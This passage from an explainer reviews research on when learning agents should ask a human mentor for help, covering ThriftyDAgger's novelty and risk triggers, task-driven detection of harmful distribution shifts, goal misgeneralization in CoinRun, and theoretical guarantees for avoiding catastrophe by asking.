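The discount multiplies Q by a number slightly below 1 for each step before the goal, so a distant goal also raises the risk score. For example, if the discount were 0.99, a robot certain to finish in 50 steps would have a Q of 0.61 and a risk of 0.39. The score is therefore better for comparing states than for estimating the chance of failure.

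The robot learns Q from past attempts, so the estimate is unreliable in states unlike any it has seen. ThriftyDAgger therefore also measures novelty. It trains several copies of the robot's policy on different samples of the person's demonstrations and checks how much their proposed actions vary. The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk is above its threshold. If it checked only novelty, it would not ask for help in familiar states that require precision, such as when it brings a spoon close to someone's mouth.

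The user chooses a budget, and the system sets the thresholds to match. With a budget of 1%, it sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of the robot's past states exceeded. The person keeps control until their actions nearly match the robot's and the risk has fallen below its median. This prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth.

In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each robot started from 30 demonstrations and then practised for 10,000 steps with help available. The table shows how often it succeeded afterwards.

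| Trigger | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted disagreement with the person (SafeDAgger) | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| The same, with longer interventions (LazyDAgger) | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| The person decides when to step in (HG-DAgger) | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Novelty or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

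Some of the gain from the combined trigger may come from extra demonstrations. In successful training episodes, the person took about 42% of the actions under that trigger but only 7% under novelty alone. Extra demonstrations can't explain all the differences, though, because the person took about 33% of the actions under risk alone, and that robot did no better by itself than the one that asked only about novelty.

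Ten people also supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. On average, they stepped in 7.9 times with ThriftyDAgger and 10.0 times with LazyDAgger. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots also completed more tasks (9.2 against 5.1) and the people found more pairs of cards (33.0 against 20.9). A real surgical robot using ThriftyDAgger successfully routed a cable around pegs in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in every attempt with help.

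The risk estimate in this trigger corresponds to the model-specific rule for classifiers, since it predicts whether the robot will succeed. The novelty check corresponds to the reject-all-shift rule, but it matters only where the robot lacks the experience to estimate risk.

### Flagging only the shifts that do harm

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, define OOD by performance instead of appearance. Let C(π) be a policy's average cost in its training environments and C′(π) its average cost in the new ones. The new environments are OOD only if

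C′(π) > C(π)

If a change of lighting doesn't affect how well a drone flies, the detector should ignore it.

The training method provides an upper bound on C(π) that holds with high probability. The robot then tries its task in n new environments. If its average cost there exceeds the bound by τ, the probability of seeing a cost that high without a harmful shift is at most

exp(−2nτ²)

In one experiment, a robot arm learned to pick up mugs, with a cost of 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failure. The bound on its average cost was 0.1. If the arm then fails to pick up two bowls in a row, τ is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the probability is at most exp(−2 × 2 × 0.81), or about 4%, which is below the usual 5% limit. In the experiments, the detectors needed four bowls in simulation and three with a real arm. Milder shifts take much longer to detect. If the arm failed on 30% of new objects, τ would be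 0.2, and the detector would need 38 attempts, including about 11 failures.

The team also trained a drone to avoid obstacles, then tested it in environments with four randomly placed obstacles, where its expected cost was almost the same as in training. A detector based on MSP flagged 100% of the test batches as OOD and one based on the maximum logit flagged 98.6%, while the new detectors flagged 0.1%.

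The detectors could also catch a shift that the drone's camera couldn't show. The drone chose its path from a depth image, which contains no sign of wind, so a detector that used only the network's outputs would have had no evidence of it. When the team turned on a fan, the drone performed worse, and at the highest wind speed, about 5 metres per second, the detectors raised an alarm. But ten flights through narrower gaps didn't trigger an alarm, because the detectors reached only 81% confidence and needed 95%.

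Both robot studies date from 2021 and used policies trained for a single task, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current robots can do. The detectors' main limitation, which applies however skilled the robot is, is that they respond only after it has performed badly. This is far more serious when the robot has crashed three drones than when it has dropped three bowls. The detectors also judge a batch of attempts, so they can't identify which action a robot should ask about. Farid and colleagues suggest using predictions of how badly the robot will perform instead, which would bring their method closer to ThriftyDAgger's risk score.

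### Two changed levels of a game

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent can do well by learning to run right and ignore the coin. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not when conditions change.

Suppose a new level places the coin halfway along a flat stretch of ground. The agent runs right as usual and touches the coin on the way. This case corresponds to C+, because the level has changed but running right still succeeds. The reject-all-shift rule would have the agent ask a mentor for help, while full-spectrum detection and the model-specific rule would let it keep playing.

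In a second level, the coin sits on a ledge that the agent usually jumps over. The ground, walls and monsters look the same as in training, and the coin takes up only a few pixels. The agent jumps over the ledge and the coin and carries on to the far wall. This is the game's version of C-, and the agent is unlikely to be uncertain, because it has jumped over many such ledges before.

Timing also matters in the second level. If the agent asks on the opening stretch, the mentor tells it to run right, which it would have done anyway. If it asks just before the jump, the mentor can direct it to the coin. Once the agent has passed the ledge, it has to find a way back. A trigger could correctly identify this level as one the agent would fail and still prompt it to ask at the wrong moment.

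Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that agents asked for help at the wrong moment. They trained one agent on the original levels and a second, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 of the changed levels. Whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its action for one step.

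Five of the triggers, including versions of MSP and entropy, used the agent's action probabilities or raw outputs. All five did better than never asking, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of the level.

The team then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns a tight sphere around the training observations and scores a new one by its distance from the centre. It did better than the other triggers, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the screen image, but it only matched a trigger that asked for help at random with a fixed probability. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking worked well because more of the questions came early, before the agent made its mistake.

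To see how much better a trigger could be, they trained two on the changed levels, which a developer usually can't do. Both did far better than the other triggers, and even better than the mentor playing alone. The trigger that received the screen as input asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features. It asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

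This suggests that the agent's features didn't represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could earn the reward by running right, without recognising the coin. Li, Lu and colleagues' classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks had the same weakness, since it could do its task without features that separate dogs from cats. A trigger that relies on such features can't react to the coin, whatever threshold the developer sets.

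### The same question in 19 environments

CoinRun is one game, so Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 simulated robot tasks. The agent had never worked with the mentor before the test. Each step under the mentor's control reduced the agent's reward by a fraction α of the average reward per step, and the final score combined results for several values of α up to 1. At α = 1, an agent that left everything to the mentor ended with about zero reward.

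A developer has to choose the threshold without access to the test environments. The team rehearsed the test by training a deliberately weak agent on a few of the training levels, then having it ask the fully trained agent for help on the rest. They used the threshold that worked best in this rehearsal for the real test. The rehearsal is realistic only if the weak agent does about as badly on the training levels as the real agent will do in the test, so the developer needs a rough estimate of the real agent's test performance. The team left out environments where they couldn't produce a suitable weak agent.

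No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random, with a probability chosen by rehearsal, was again among the strongest methods. Triggers based on the agent's outputs did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, the reverse of the result in CoinRun with the moved coin. Deep SVDD was the only OOD detector of its kind in the comparison, so these results are weak evidence of how other detectors would do.

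Danesh and colleagues also looked for the cause of the poor results. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test conditions made little difference in most environments, but replacing the trigger with one trained in the test environment brought large gains in 10 environments. The main problem was therefore that a threshold on a single score is too simple a way to decide when to ask for help.

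### The theoretical case for asking about what is new

These experiments only modestly support using novelty as a trigger for asking for help. The theoretical argument for it starts from the premise that some errors are irreversible, so an agent can't learn to avoid them by making them.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that sees an input x in each of T rounds and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through every round is the product of the payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds and almost no chance of getting through 10,000. The total risk therefore has to shrink as T grows, a much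 stricter requirement than a low average error rate.

The agent never sees the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. To use an answer again, it needs some reason to think that what was safe for one input is safe for a similar one. This is the assumption of "local generalization". If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, there is a constant L such that

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

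Copying what the mentor did at x′ adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two inputs. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.05, the added risk is at most 0.005.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. For example, the inputs might fall into 10,000 small sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one, where knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. With L at 1, each mistake adds an average risk of only 0.0025%, but the chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose share of rounds spent asking falls to zero faces near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

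To rule out such cases, they also assume that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. Their agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In occasional, randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. In other rounds, it picks a policy according to the weights and checks which action that policy proposes. It then finds the nearest earlier input for which the mentor, when asked, chose that same action. If that input is too far away, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

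This test of novelty depends on the proposed action as well as the input. An agent that has asked about many similar inputs will still ask again if the mentor never chose the proposed action for any of them. The reject-all-shift rule depends only on the input, so it would let the agent act.

The guarantee comes from limiting both the number of mistakes and the harm each one can do. Suppose a single number describes each input and T is one million. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/3) = 100 mistakes. It acts only within a distance of T^(−2/3) = 0.0001 of an earlier input, so each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001L, for a total of about 0.01L. The limit on questions is T^(5/6) = 100,000, or one round in ten. As T grows, both the total added risk and the share of rounds with questions fall to zero.

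The agent asks most of those 100,000 questions at random and learns the mentor's policy from the answers. Only about 10,000 concern novel inputs, if the inputs span a range of length 1. Asking at random also did well in CoinRun, but that agent learned nothing from the answers, so the reason was different.

The guarantee weakens quickly as inputs become more complex. With ten numbers per input instead of one, the same formula allows about 720,000 questions in a million rounds. A camera image has thousands of numbers, so the agent would need a much simpler description of what it sees.

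That description also has to include whatever determines the right action. In CoinRun, the agent's features barely distinguish a ledge with a coin from one without, so the distance between the two is close to zero, even though the mentor would act differently in each case. The inequality could then hold only if L were enormous, which would make the guarantee useless. Plaut and colleagues note that an OOD detector could supply the distances, but in CoinRun a detector using the agent's features missed the coin.

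Their model also compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it doesn't count the harm an agent does by getting itself into a bad situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to actions that can't be undone. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help can't tell which is which. Under some earlier measures, an agent that chose Hell would count as a success, because no later action could improve its position. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare the rewards each collects on its own path. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking can both fall to zero.

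### What a mentor's answer buys

An agent that asks about novel inputs will sometimes ask when its own action would have been right. It can't know this in advance, and without an answer for a similar input to support the action, it might have been right only by luck. The model-specific rule still counts such a question as a trigger error.

An unnecessary question can still be useful if the agent learns from the answer. Suppose an agent treats an answer as valid within a distance of 0.1. It meets an input at 0.5, proposes to brake and asks, and the mentor also brakes. The agent can then brake without asking whenever an input falls between 0.4 and 0.6. If 300 later inputs fall in that range, the agent avoids up to 300 questions by having asked one.

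This changes the break-even point for asking. Let V be the value of an answer for later inputs, measured in units of the cost of one question. With p as the probability that the agent is right and c as the cost of an error, the agent should ask if

(1 − p)c + V > 1

If c is 5 and V is 0.5, the agent should ask when it is less than 90% likely to be right, instead of 80%. V tends to be high early on, when few answers cover future inputs, and it falls as answers accumulate or fewer rounds remain. An agent can therefore ask about nearly everything unfamiliar at first and later ask only when it is likely to be wrong.

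V is zero for a system that doesn't learn from the answers. Trinh and colleagues' agent used the mentor's action for one step and then forgot it, so it would have needed the same help in the next level. ThriftyDAgger retrains the robot after every episode, so one intervention can improve later attempts. A hospital classifier that sends a scan to a doctor will do no better on future scans unless someone uses the diagnosis to retrain or recalibrate it.

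An agent without a mentor faces a harder problem. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study such an agent, which can either follow its existing policy or do nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the reward changes gradually as inputs become less familiar. If the agent does nothing, it doesn't find out what acting would have earned.

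They prove that if extreme inputs are common enough, an agent that acts in the first round whatever the input can have an infinite expected loss. But if every input is very unfamiliar, no agent can guarantee good results, because the only way to learn whether acting helps is to risk catastrophe. Their algorithm acts within a trusted region around familiar inputs and stops acting in parts of that region where acting has proved harmful. It assumes that doing nothing is safe, which would be false for a car moving at speed in heavy traffic.
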